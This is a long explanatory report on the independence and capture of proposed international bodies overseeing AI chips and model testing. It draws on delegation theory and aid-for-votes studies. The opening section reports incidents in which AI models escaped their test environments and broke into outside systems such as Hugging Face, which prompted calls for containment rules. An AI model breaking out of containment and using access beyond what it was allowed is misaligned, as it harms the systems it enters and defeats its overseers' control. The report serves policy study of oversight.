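# Independence and Capture of International Bodies Overseeing AI Compute and AI Evaluation

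## What an international AI oversight body would do, and what independence and capture mean

An international AI oversight body would be an organisation that several states set up to monitor the development of advanced AI. It might track the specialised chips and data centres that companies use to train large models, test the models for dangerous abilities, or do both. No such body with binding powers of inspection exists yet. In a 2024 statement, Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, scientists proposed an international body that would bring national AI safety authorities together and ensure that states register models. In the autumn of 2026, heads of government, researchers and the head of the United Nations all took up the idea within about two months.

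Nearly everyone who asks for oversight wants it to be independent. Independence is hard to arrange because the states and companies being overseen are also the most likely to hold votes in the oversight body, fund it, lend it staff and decide what it can see.

### The calls of autumn 2026

The appeals followed a series of incidents in which AI models got out of their test environments and broke into outside systems, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

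On 21 September Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the office of the President of the Republic of Finland published with 22 signatures. Frontier models are the most capable ones at a given time. The leaders wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, with enough access for evaluators to judge the risks. They wanted governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They asked UN member states only to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds, which they did not specify. The United States, China, Britain and France had not signed at launch, according to Hindustan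 Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission supported the call, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, made a narrower request in an open letter published on 13 October. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, they wanted an international body to oversee containment standards (rules that keep a model from reaching systems outside its test environment) and incident reporting, but only for AI with advanced hacking abilities. The body would keep a registry of significant security incidents and eventually open it to the public. Frontier models would at first stay air-gapped (disconnected from outside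 networks) and under independent oversight.

Not everyone thought the incidents called for a new institution. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign, and has blamed the incidents mainly on engineering failures. The scientists who signed conceded part of this, describing "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" in a passage quoted in Lowyat.NET's *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, said the EU's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue systems.

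António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, made his appeal on 23 November at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados. He asked member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, "backed by independent and credible oversight", in the words that Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* carried. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) listed six elements:

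- shared safety measures
- common approaches to testing
- safeguards and standards
- basic transparency requirements
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- support for countries that need help to put all this into practice

The list does not name an overseer. Three days earlier, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, had said that the framework was neither a treaty nor regulation and that countries could use it to build their own safety infrastructure.

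None of the three appeals created a body. According to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*, the Bridgetown closing statement was a political call without firm funding pledges, and there was no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. The closest to a joint undertaking by governments and developers was Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed on 9 November, between the appeals. It set up no new organisation either, but its wording on access is relevant to the discussion below.

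### Two jobs: watching compute and testing models

Compute oversight means tracking or inspecting the advanced chips and data centres on which companies train and run large AI models. It usually has three parts. A chip register records who owns each advanced chip and where it is. Inspectors visit data centres to check the register against the machines in the racks. Developers report how many calculations each large training run took, on which chips, and over what period.

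These records are worth most together, because each one limits what an owner can plausibly claim in the others. Take an invented data centre with 10,000 chips, each able to do 10¹⁵ calculations a second. If the chips run at 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds), they perform

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ calculations.

If the owner reports a run of 10²⁶ calculations over those 90 days, some chips must be missing from the register, because the site could have done only about 7.8 × 10²⁵ at full speed. If the owner reports 10²⁵, about two thirds of the work the chips did is still unexplained, and an inspector would want to see the usage logs.

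To do this, a body would depend first on states, which would have to require owners to register chips and report training runs, hand over customs and export records, and let foreign inspectors into buildings that may also be used for military work. It would also need sales records from chip makers, logs of power and chip use from data-centre operators, and honest reports of training runs from developers.

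None of the autumn appeals explicitly asked for compute oversight, though the "verification" in the Finnish-Norwegian text could include it. In Bridgetown, discussion of computing power was mainly about sharing it. Participants proposed regional pools of chips for poorer countries, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Compute oversight becomes hard to avoid in more drastic plans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that states halt dangerous advances in AI capabilities, and nobody could verify such a halt without some information about the chips.

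Model evaluation is the testing of an AI model for dangerous capabilities or unsafe behaviour, before or after release. An evaluator might test how far the model can break into a protected computer network, or give it a task with limits and check whether it keeps to them. What the evaluator learns depends heavily on the kind of access it has. An evaluator with ordinary customer access sees the released version, with the filters that make it refuse harmful requests. The evaluator needs a version without those filters to find out what the model could do for a person who got round them, and needs it weeks before release to influence the release. The evaluator also has to publish its findings if they are to warn anyone.

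Here an oversight body would depend mainly on companies, which hold the models as files on their own machines. The developers who signed in Paris promised to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". These qualifications give developers considerable room to decline. The signatories also agreed to publish the "non-sensitive" findings of their evaluations, but did not settle who decides what is sensitive.

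States also influence model evaluation. According to CNA, the Trump administration lifted a block in October that had kept American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models. The institute is a government body that tests models, and while the block was in place, a company's willingness to cooperate would not have been enough to give it early access.

### Delegation, pooling and two kinds of independence

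States can hand power to an international body in two ways. They can delegate, which means giving the body or its staff the power to decide or act on their behalf, as when the director of an oversight body may send inspectors to a data centre without asking anyone. They can also pool their authority, which means giving up their individual vetoes and binding themselves to joint votes, as when members decide on each inspection by a two-thirds vote that also binds the states that voted against it. A body can have much of one and little of the other. The Finnish-Norwegian proposal is too brief to classify with confidence. It describes an institution that convenes states once a threshold is crossed, which seems to leave the important decision with those states, but the leaders gave no voting rule.

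Formal independence is the protection from outside instruction in a body's founding text, such as a fixed term for its head, its own budget and a ban on taking orders from governments. Actual independence is how far the body in practice chooses its work and reaches its findings without interference. Anyone can assess formal independence by reading the treaty, but assessing actual independence requires looking at the body's conduct, such as which sites inspectors visited, which reports came out late and what changed between draft and final version. Much of this conduct is hidden from outsiders.

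A body can have either kind of independence without having power. The UN already has a panel of 40 experts on AI, which Guterres described as "fully independent" when he presented its preliminary report in July, in the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). The panel assesses the effects of AI on economies and societies, but it has no right to enter a data centre or test an unreleased model, so a government or company that wanted to avoid inspection would have little reason to interfere with it. Bodies that can withhold or forbid something are under more pressure, which is one reason an advisory panel's independence may not show how independent an inspectorate would be.

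### Capture and hollowing-out

An oversight body can fail its mandate through capture or hollowing-out. Capture means a body with a general mandate comes to serve the interest of a particular state, group of states or industry. Hollowing-out means a body keeps its legal powers but loses the staff, money, information or cases it needs to use them.

A hypothetical inspectorate has twenty inspectors and a treaty right to enter any large data centre in two rival countries, Northland and Southland, which have about equally many. In one scenario, Northland gets its candidate appointed as head of inspections and pays most of the travel budget. After five years, the inspectors make forty visits a year to Southland and two to Northland, and their reports on Northland's companies have become much less critical. The inspectorate is active and well funded, but Northland has captured it. In the other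 scenario, neither country wants inspections. They let the budget shrink, leave posts empty until only four inspectors remain, and send their chip records a year late. The inspectorate makes one visit a year to each country and reports on it fairly. Nobody has captured it, but it has lost most of its capacity to inspect.

The two problems need different remedies. More money would help the hollowed-out inspectorate, but the captured one would probably spend it on more visits to Southland. Giving an impartial head of inspections a secure term might end the capture without filling the sixteen empty posts.

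In practice, a shortage of information can produce the same lopsided pattern of inspections as capture. If only Northland withholds its records, inspectors will visit Southland more because they have records to work with there. Forty visits to Southland and two to Northland would also be reasonable if Southland had twenty times as many data centres, so a claim of capture needs a baseline for what an impartial body would have done.

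### Six levers of control

States and companies can influence an oversight body by six means.

1. Votes. Members can block or reverse decisions in the body's assembly or board. How easily they can do so depends on the override rule, the share of members' votes needed to reverse a decision of the body. In a body of 30 states, 16 can cancel a director's order to inspect if the rule is a simple majority, and 23 if it is three quarters. If the order needs majority approval beforehand, opponents only have to keep 15 states from voting yes.

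2. Appointments. Somebody chooses the head, the board and the expert panels, and somebody can decline to reappoint them. A head who hopes for a second term has a reason to please whoever grants it. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, treat the choice of Guterres's successor as critical for the UN's work on AI for much the same reason: a good deal of that work took shape under one office-holder.

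3. Money. Contributors can pay late, pay less or attach conditions. Earmarked funding consists of contributions that the donor ties to a purpose of its choice, so that a donor might pay for tests on biological weapons and for nothing else. Guterres has proposed a global fund for building AI capacity, with initial pledges of about three billion dollars; the Bridgetown statement names no donors, according to Berliner Zeitung, so it is too early to say what conditions would come with the money.

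4. Staffing. Governments and companies can lend experts and call them back, and an expert who expects to return to an old employer may hesitate to embarrass it. The problem is likely to be sharp in AI. Gill has pointed out that many countries lack the people to develop AI and the capacity to test models from elsewhere, so a new body would probably recruit from the few countries and laboratories it was supposed to oversee.

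5. Access to information. The body can only judge what it sees, and for both of its jobs others hold the chip records, the logs and the models.

6. The threat to leave. A state can withdraw, or let it be known that it might, and a company can stop cooperating. Development of the most advanced models is concentrated in very few countries, so a body that lost the United States or China would lose much of what it existed to oversee. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, suggested one counterweight in his message to the Bridgetown summit. He argued that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the principles of the Paris appeal, which would make staying outside more expensive.

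A company without a seat on the oversight body has no vote, but it may still influence the body through money, staff and information. For model evaluation, information is probably the strongest of the three.

### The worry about a body that nobody controls

A body free of all six levers might answer to nobody, which is a serious concern, so not all of the levers should be treated as threats. Its inspectors would know where the chips are and what unreleased models can do, and thieves and rival governments would want those secrets. The body would also sometimes be wrong. A false alarm could delay a useful product for months, a missed danger could be far worse, and the people harmed would want somewhere to complain. Its officials might also develop interests of their own, such as a larger budget or a longer list of dangers to investigate.

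Independence also raises the question of who gave such officials the right to decide. Guterres argues that the UN should lead on AI because it is the only body that represents the whole world. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, complained at the same summit that small states often get no chance to share their perspective on rules that affect them. Insulating an oversight body from its members would protect it from American and Chinese influence, but it would also deny small states like Barbados a say.

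Members therefore ordinarily use votes, appointments and budgets to hold a body to its mandate, but they can also use them to bend that mandate. Capture is the narrower charge that someone has turned a general mandate to a particular party's advantage. A state might, for example, withhold its dues until an unwelcome report is changed. It will very likely describe this as budget discipline, and outsiders can find it difficult to distinguish from an assembly legitimately cutting a budget after a public audit. Founders can try to limit members to setting the mandate and auditing the accounts, and keep them out of choosing sites and wording findings. This division is easy to write into a treaty but harder to maintain once a powerful member dislikes a finding.

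## Theory: why states delegate power and when they take it back

Governments set up inspectorates even when they dislike inspection and could refuse, and they sometimes give these bodies powers that later prove inconvenient. Political scientists have two main explanations, which differ on how much control member governments should keep.

### Agents and trustees

In *Delegation under anarchy*, Hawkins, Lake and colleagues (2006) treat an international body as the agent of its member states, the principals. The principals grant it authority conditionally, limited in time or scope, and they must be able to take that authority back. They delegate because the body can do something that they do badly alone. It may have expertise that few governments can afford, or it may make their promises to each other more believable, for example by settling disputes about whether someone has broken a treaty.

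In return, states risk slack, the theory's term for independent action they do not want. Inspectors might shirk by filing short reports and skipping the difficult sites. They might also pull policy towards their own preferences. For example, inspectors who think a treaty is too lax could start visiting small university computing clusters that it left out. States try to prevent both by selecting staff carefully, monitoring them and punishing disobedience. Monitoring can mean random audits ("police patrols") or waiting for complaints from people the agent has affected ("fire alarms"), according to notes on Kiewiet and McCubbins's *The Logic of Delegation* on adambrown.info. All these controls take money and attention, even when the agent is loyal.

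Because of these controls, a body with a broad mandate may still have little freedom. Hawkins and colleagues distinguish discretion, the leeway its mandate deliberately grants, from autonomy, the room for independent action that remains once the controls are in place. Their example is the UN weapons inspectors in Iraq, who had wide discretion over which sites to visit but little autonomy, because the United States and other members of the Security Council constantly pressed them for particular results.

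Giandomenico Majone and Karen Alter think some bodies are useful because nobody can instruct them. Majone's *Two Logics of Delegation* (2001) separates delegation for expertise from delegation for credibility. Everyone knows that a government that promises low inflation will be tempted to break the promise before an election. The promise is more credible if the government gives the job of keeping it to a central bank that it cannot instruct. A body with this kind of independence is a trustee. Alter's *Agents or Trustees?* (2008) applies the idea to international courts. States choose judges for their professional reputation and want them to use their own judgement, so a government that dislikes a ruling mostly has to argue against it.

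Compute oversight between rival states seems to call for a trustee. Suppose two hypothetical countries, Northland and Southland, agree to cap the size of training runs. Northland already knows what its own companies are doing, so it needs an inspectorate to report on Southland. It will believe the report only if Southland cannot edit it, and Southland will want the same assurance about the report on Northland. The case for a trustee is more mixed in model evaluation. A small state that wants to know whether a foreign model is dangerous mainly needs expertise, and an agent that takes instructions from that state might be good enough.

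The trustee account is weaker in international politics, however, because an international trustee depends on states that can stop paying or leave, whereas a domestic central bank is backed by a legal system.

### What an override rule protects

The override rule determines how far a body can move from its members' wishes before they reverse its decision. Suppose five states want testing regimes of strictness 0, 2, 5, 7 and 10, and each prefers decisions closer to its own number. The body's decision is safe if no alternative would get enough of the states' votes to replace it.

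| Votes needed to override | Safe decisions | Outcome if the staff want 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 5 only | 5 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 to 7 | 7 |
| 5 of 5 | 0 to 10 | 9 |

If three votes are enough to overturn a decision, the states at 0, 2 and 5 will overturn a decision at 6, because they all prefer 5. A decision at 5 stands, since only two states want something lower and only two want something higher. If the rule requires four votes, a decision at 7 stands because only three states want something lower, but a decision at 8 does not, because four do. If all five must agree, the state at 10 will block any reduction and the state at 0 will block any increase, so any decision between them stands.

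Staff who understand the rule will pick the safe decision closest to their own view, so the members will never need to override them. We can therefore learn very little about independence from a record with no overrides. Under the three-vote rule, for example, the body might have wanted 9 but chosen 5 every time.

The body also has more discretion if the states can only cancel its decision, leaving no testing at all (strictness 0). It could then set strictness as high as 10 even under the three-vote rule, because only the states at 0 and 2 would prefer no testing. The state at 5 is equally far from both outcomes, so it has no reason to vote for cancelling.

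A unanimity rule protects a body's decisions, because they stand unless every state agrees to override them, but it also lets a single state block appointments. If all five states must agree on each new inspector or judge, any one of them can refuse every candidate and leave every post empty. The United States blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body in this way.

Founders could require unanimity for overrides but only a simple majority for appointments. The posts would then be easier to fill, but any three states could choose the officials, and they would probably choose someone close to 5, who would have little reason to use the freedom to decide on 9. Founders could also keep officials in place until the states agree on successors. A hostile state would then gain nothing by blocking an appointment, but a state that liked the current officials would have a reason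 to block one.

### Influence outside the rules

Powerful states often accept fewer votes than they could probably insist on. Randall Stone's *Controlling Institutions* (2011) argues that they do so because they can intervene informally when an issue matters enough to them. A state with attractive alternatives outside an organisation cannot credibly promise to obey a rule that hurts it on an issue it cares intensely about. Weaker states know this but still want the powerful state inside, so they tolerate occasional exceptions in return for formal rules that favour them in ordinary business. Stone writes in the conclusion that formal rules "are generally designed to protect the weak", while informal influence mainly serves the powerful.

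The bargain limits how often the powerful state can intervene. *A theory of international organization* (Stone, 2011), a chapter of the same book, defines power by a state's outside options and legitimacy by voluntary participation. If the powerful state intervenes too often, other states lose their reason to take part, so the organisation becomes less useful to everyone, including the powerful state. Stone thinks that the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial crisis, favoured American preferences so heavily that it lost much of its legitimacy in the developing world. The UN Security Council, by contrast, failed to support American policy in the former Yugoslavia and Iraq, and the United States went around it.

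According to Stone, the IMF's weak executive board and strong management leave a back channel open to the United States. *The Limits of Expertise in International Organizations* (Malis, Rosendorff and Smith, 2026) describes an earlier account by Stone in which the United States also gets better information, because the staff keep the American board members well informed about loan negotiations and the other members uninformed. Votes still count, but mostly indirectly. The IMF's rules tell the chairman to ascertain "the sense of the meeting" instead of holding a formal vote, which in practice means estimating who would win one.

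A theory like this risks explaining any outcome. Malis and colleagues cite an American government report on more than 500 development loans that came to a vote between January 1977 and April 1978. The United States voted against 10 and abstained on 17, and all 27 went through. A defender of the theory can say that the United States did not care enough to block them, but could have credited informal influence if it had succeeded. Stone partly avoids this problem by specifying in advance that American influence over the IMF should appear as exceptions to the rules, made for countries that matter to the United States when those countries urgently need money. For an AI inspectorate, the equivalent would be years of ordinary visits followed by an exemption for one important site.

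### When the dominant state leaves

Unlike Stone's formal model, the model by Malis and colleagues includes a staff with interests of its own. It has a dominant state, many other members and a secretariat that recommends development projects. Each project has a public value, which nobody observes exactly, and a political value to the dominant state, which everyone can see. The staff study the public value, and their expertise is the precision of what they learn. If they recommend a project, they publish their assessment, and the members then vote.

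The staff do not care about development or politics. They only want approvals. Say they gain *b* when a project passes, spend *c* preparing it and lose *r* in reputation if it fails. With a probability *p* of approval, recommending is worthwhile if

*pb* − (1 − *p*)*r* − *c* ≥ 0, which means *p* ≥ (*c* + *r*) / (*b* + *r*).

With *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and *r* = 1, they need at least an even chance.

That chance depends on the dominant state. If it holds a share α of the votes, below one half, a project it supports needs only (1 − 2α) / (2 − 2α) of the other members' votes, while a project it opposes needs 1 / (2 − 2α). If α is 30 per cent, these shares are about 29 and 71 per cent. The staff therefore recommend weaker projects when the dominant state supports them and hold back decent ones when it opposes them. Malis and colleagues call this "shading", and it can happen without any threat from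 the dominant state.

Expertise reduces the shading. Reports from staff who know little persuade few members, and the dominant state's block of votes can decide the outcome. Once the staff know a great deal, members follow their reports, good projects pass without the dominant state's votes, and the staff stop adjusting to its wishes. More expertise can help the dominant state at first, because the staff grow bolder and some of the extra projects suit it, but beyond a certain point further expertise leaves it worse off.

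In the extreme case of perfect expertise, the dominant state's average gain from an approved project is

η(2τ − 1) − κ,

where τ is the share of projects it likes, η is how much it gains from a project it likes or loses from one it dislikes, and κ is its share of the cost. With η = 5 and κ = 0.5, it gains 0.5 per project if it likes 60 per cent of them and loses 0.5 if it likes half. At half or below, it can never gain, so it leaves or does not join.

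The model also implies an upper limit on the dominant state's vote share. As that share approaches one half, decisions depend almost entirely on political value, and the other members leave because they could spend their money better at home. They may still want the dominant state to have a substantial share of the votes, because inexpert staff otherwise recommend very little. Malis and colleagues see this bargain in the early IMF, where the United States provided about 60 per cent of the funds and agreed to limit its votes to 30 per cent. The other members have since grown richer and the staff more expert. The model predicts that these changes reduce the American share of both funds and votes, and the vote share has dropped to about 16 per cent.

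The model is about lending and needs some changes to apply to inspection. Its "projects" become visits to data centres. If two rival powers host about equally many visits, and each welcomes visits to the other but dislikes visits at home, competent and impartial inspectors would please each of them about half the time. In the model, that is enough to make a dominant state leave. But this result assumes that a state gains as much from a welcome visit as it loses from an unwelcome one, and a government that feared its rival's AI more than it disliked visitors might well stay. The main version of the model also assumes that the dominant state places no weight on the public value. Malis and colleagues report the same basic results when it places some weight on it, but the conflict disappears if the public value is its overriding concern. Whether Washington and Beijing would stay therefore depends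 a good deal on how dangerous they think advanced AI is.

A dissatisfied state can also move an issue to another institution without leaving the first. For example, the countries that produce most patents moved intellectual property from the World Intellectual Property Organization, its obvious home, to the World Trade Organization because enforcement was better there (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001, *The Rational Design of International Institutions*). States that found an AI body too strict could similarly move the issue to a laxer one.

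### Capture by industry

Companies usually have no power to create or abolish an international body, so in Hawkins and colleagues' terms they are third parties, not principals. They can lobby the governments that are principals or approach the body's staff directly.

*The Theory of Economic Regulation* (George Stigler, 1971) explains why an industry often gets the regulation it wants. For example, a testing rule might cost five AI developers 200 million dollars each and be worth four dollars to each of 500 million people. The total benefit would be two billion dollars and the total cost one billion, but each developer would have good reason to hire lobbyists, while hardly anyone would spend time defending four dollars. In Stigler's account, an industry may also want strict rules that keep competitors out, so a large AI developer might favour expensive tests that a small rival could not afford.

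In their edited volume *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue that people diagnose capture too readily. Under their definition, anyone alleging capture must show that regulation repeatedly shifted away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry intended and caused the shift. They also treat capture as a matter of degree, so a partly captured regulator may still be better than none. Intent is hard for outsiders to prove, and requiring it excludes regulators who drift towards an industry without anyone planning it.

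Relying on companies for information can cause such drift. Manufacturers usually know more than the regulator about their processes and the cost of regulating them, and the gap is probably wider in AI, where the developer holds the model. If a developer runs ten safety tests and hands over only the six with reassuring results, even an honest evaluator with no ties to the company will reach a conclusion that is too favourable.

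Economists have a partial answer to this, which Malis and colleagues use for a different purpose. Withholding information tends to backfire when the recipient can check it afterwards, because the recipient assumes the worst about whatever is missing. An evaluator who saw six results but knew that ten tests existed could treat the missing four as failures. This does not work if the evaluator does not know how many tests there were, or cannot repeat any of them. So a duty to register tests before running them might do more for an evaluator's independence than a ban on industry funding.

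International bodies may also come to serve an industry's interests through a member state. Malis and colleagues cite evidence from Broz and Hawes that the IMF responds to the interests of large American banks as well as those of the American government. Outsiders can find it hard to distinguish capture by a state from capture by its industry.

### The fear of a runaway bureaucracy

Some critics worry more about the staff. Andrew Guzman named this worry in *International Organizations and the Frankenstein Problem* (2013). States create organisations they cannot fully control, and they fear what those organisations may do. Guzman thought that states had mostly responded by keeping organisations weak, and had lost useful cooperation as a result. Economists in the tradition of William Niskanen argue that staff want bigger budgets and a wider remit.

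Hawkins and colleagues observe that critics accuse international organisations both of escaping their creators' control and of obeying powerful countries too readily. Both charges can be true, but of different bodies. Hawkins and colleagues think an international body is not inherently harder to control than a domestic agency. Koremenos and colleagues go further and say that states rarely let international institutions become significant autonomous actors.

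The most direct reply comes from Lall (2023). *A Theory of Institutional Performance* compares the incentives of states and international officials and concludes that states are more likely than officials to behave opportunistically in ways that damage an organisation's work. It also argues that founders cannot reliably create or maintain autonomy through institutional design, and that autonomy comes instead from certain kinds of tasks and from working alliances that shield officials from states. If that is right, a carefully written charter for an AI body would do less to protect its autonomy than its drafters hope.

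For an inspectorate, the fear of a runaway body seems the weaker of the two, because inspectors depend on the states they inspect for visas, records and access to sites. Secrets could still leak, but that can happen without the inspectorate trying to gain power.

### Predictions that evidence can test

These theories make the same predictions in many cases, so the useful evidence comes from cases where their predictions differ. Changes within one body, such as a new funder or a finding that angers a powerful member, are more informative than comparisons between independent and dependent bodies. States prefer to delegate to agents who share their goals, and they may leave a body alone because they expect it to be harmless. If so, its good record would be weak evidence of how it would behave under pressure.

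| Theory | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Principal and agent | Findings move towards whoever controls the next budget or reappointment | Officials hoping for a second term act just like those who cannot have one |
| Trustee | Rivals accept unwelcome findings more readily from a body that neither can instruct | Rivals reject them just as often, whatever the body's protections |
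| Override rules | Where both overrides and appointments need unanimity, opponents attack the appointments | Opponents leave posts alone and go after individual decisions |
| Informal governance | Exceptions cluster in cases that matter greatly to a powerful state | The same tilt runs through routine business |
| Exit model | Dominant states threaten to leave more often as staff become expert and harder to sway | They threaten inexpert bodies just as often |
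| Industry capture through information | Findings favour companies most where companies supply most of the evidence, even without payments | Evaluators reach the same findings once they have their own data |
| Runaway bureaucracy | Performance suffers most where states have the least control | Performance suffers most where states interfere, as Lall expects |

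## Statistical studies of what states gain from seats, staff and money

Many states hold a seat in an international body for only a few years, so researchers can estimate what a seat is worth by comparing the same country with and without one. They have done this for the UN Security Council, the board of the World Bank and the committee that chooses World Heritage sites. Studies of staff, judges and budgets usually lack such a comparison.

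### Comparing a country with itself

The Security Council has five permanent members with veto power (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten rotating members that serve two-year terms. If rotating members receive more foreign aid than other countries, the seat may not be the reason. Regional powers such as Brazil win seats more often than Laos or Paraguay, and donors may care more about regional powers whether or not they hold a seat. Countries also campaign for seats, and *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025) reports that states that give more aid are more likely to win one.

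Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, dealt with this by estimating, for developing countries between 1946 and 2001,

ln(American aid) = country's usual level + year effect + regional trend + β × seat,

where "seat" is 1 in the years a country sits on the council and 0 in other years. The first term absorbs whatever makes a country permanently attractive to donors, so β measures only how its aid changes when it has a seat. Their estimate of β was 0.466, and since e^0.466 ≈ 1.59, a seat goes with about 59 per cent more American aid. Without the first three terms, β was 1.527, which would mean that council members received more than four and a half times as much aid as others. Most of that gap came from the kind of country that wins seats.

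The 59 per cent estimate is imprecise enough that the average alone would be weak evidence, since its standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly zero to 155 per cent. The timing of the aid is more convincing. Members cannot stand for immediate re-election, so a country loses its seat on a fixed date whatever it does. If the seat causes the increase, aid should rise around the election and fall after the term.

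| Year | American aid compared with usual | UN aid compared with usual |
|---|---|---|
| Year before election | −4% | 0% |
| Year of election | +52% | +7% |
| First year on the council | +55% | +10% |
| Second year on the council | +104% | +19% |
| First year after | +22% | +13% |
| Second year after | +16% | +4% |

Figures for single years are noisy, but American aid was clearly higher from the election to the end of the term than in the years before and after. The pattern in UN aid is weaker and appears later, partly because the UN figures record money paid out, while the American figures record money promised.

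Kuziemko and Werker also tested whether members gained more aid during crises, which countries could not have predicted when they campaigned for seats. Cameroon and Angola, for example, were on the council during the American push for war in Iraq in 2003. The study sorted years by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned the council. Members received essentially no extra American aid in the quietest third of years and nearly 170 per cent more in the busiest third. Vote buying explains this pattern, and the loss of the extra aid once a term ended, better than the possibility that membership merely brought a country's poverty to the world's attention.

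It is hard to tell whether the money changed any votes, because nobody can observe how a member would have voted without the aid. Governments also often drop a resolution they expect to lose, as they did with the one that would have authorised the Iraq invasion.

This method also cannot measure what a permanent member gains, because a state that never leaves office cannot be compared with itself out of office. This matters for AI because the United States and China would probably want permanent seats in an oversight body. The evidence on rotating seats is mostly about small and medium-sized states, although it sometimes shows what a large state was willing to pay them.

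### Favours that come through another body

A seat can be valuable because of what the body hands out or because someone outside it wants the member's vote. The Security Council hands out no aid, so its members gain because outsiders want their votes. Some of those gains come through organisations that are supposed to be separate from the Council.

Kuziemko and Werker studied UN development aid from 1960 to 2001. A council seat was associated with 8 per cent more aid on average, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but with 53 per cent more in the busiest years. Among individual agencies, only UNICEF, the UN children's fund, showed a clear effect, an increase of about 63 per cent in busy years. Every head of UNICEF from 1947 until the time of the study was American. This suggests that Washington used the agency to reward council members, though the money may have been American,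 because donors can earmark their contributions to UN agencies.

The World Bank, which lends to developing countries, shows a similar pattern. In *Development aid and international politics*, Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2009) followed 157 countries from 1970 to 2004 and found that temporary council members received more projects, even after accounting for economic and political differences between countries. Their loans were no larger. On average, their projects were no more likely than others to get a bad quality rating, except in countries with a lot of short-term debt, so political favours do not always lower the quality of projects.

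A powerful state might offer smaller members of an AI body aid or market access in return for votes against an inspection. It might also get the AI body to treat a country leniently in return for that country's vote in another organization. The second trade would be harder to detect, since nothing in the AI body's own work would explain the leniency.

The sums are small by the standards of the AI industry. Kuziemko and Werker estimate the typical gain at 16 million dollars a year from the United States and 1 million from the UN, rising to 45 million and 8 million in busy years. If a vote in an AI body could delay a model worth billions, a company or its government could afford to offer much more.

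### Seats in the body that decides

The World Bank's board makes most of the Bank's major decisions. Kaja and Werker (2010) report in *Corporate Governance at the World Bank and the Dilemma of Global Governance* that developing countries on the board can expect more than twice as much money as other countries from the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), the arm of the Bank that lends mainly to middle-income countries. The extra money averages about 60 million dollars, and the amount grows when many countries want loans. Kaja and Werker think that informal norms in the boardroom are a more likely cause than the votes themselves. This fits Stone's account of informal influence, except that borrowers benefit rather than the dominant state.

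They found no significant bonus at the International Development Association (IDA), the Bank's arm for the poorest countries. IDA divides most of its money by a formula that relies heavily on staff ratings of each country's policies. Board members did receive more from IDA before 1989, but their advantage disappeared as the ratings came to count for more, and they do not seem to have obtained better ratings instead. Other things changed around 1989, including the end of the Cold War, so the formula may not be the only cause. Still, the result suggests a fairly easy way to protect an inspectorate. If a published formula picked the data centres to visit, for instance by number of chips, members would have less to bargain over case by case. They would probably argue about the formula instead, as IDA's donors did from the late 1980s, when they pressed for ratings that covered their own concerns,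 such as the environment and military spending.

UNESCO's World Heritage Committee is a closer parallel to model evaluation, because experts examine each case and a political body then decides what to do with their report. Countries nominate sites, two expert organisations assess them, and a committee of 21 states then inscribes each site on the World Heritage List, refers it back for more information, defers it for a major revision or rejects it for good. *The politicization of UNESCO World Heritage decision making* (Bertacchini, Liuzza and colleagues, 2016) compared the experts' advice with the committee's decisions on 290 nominations between 2003 and 2012.

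| Experts' advice | Nominations | Committee more generous | Committee agreed | Committee stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inscribe | 159 | not possible | 154 | 5 |
| Refer | 31 | 25 | 5 | 1 |
| Defer | 80 | 52 | 27 | 1 |
| Reject | 20 | 12 | 8 | 0 |

The committee gave countries a better result than the experts advised in 89 of the 131 cases where it could, or 68 per cent, and was stricter than the experts only seven times in all. A seat on the committee raised a country's chance of an upgrade by about 15 percentage points, but this estimate was only weakly significant and did not hold in every version of the analysis. The general leniency was much larger than any advantage to members. Studies that compare members with non-members miss favours that a body does for everyone. If the members of an AI body voted on evaluators' reports, each might soften the reports on the others' companies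 and expect the same in return, and no single member would then look favoured.

Bertacchini and colleagues also found that cultural sites were about 30 percentage points more likely to get an upgrade than natural ones, probably because the criteria for cultural sites are more subjective. A treaty that told evaluators to look for "unacceptable risk" would leave more room for politics than one that named a test and a pass mark. The committee rarely votes, so the researchers analysed what its members said in formal sessions. Members were more likely to support nominations from countries that voted like them in the UN General Assembly, and from their own former colonies. Countries that sent larger delegations did better too, but they may have sent more people because they expected to win.

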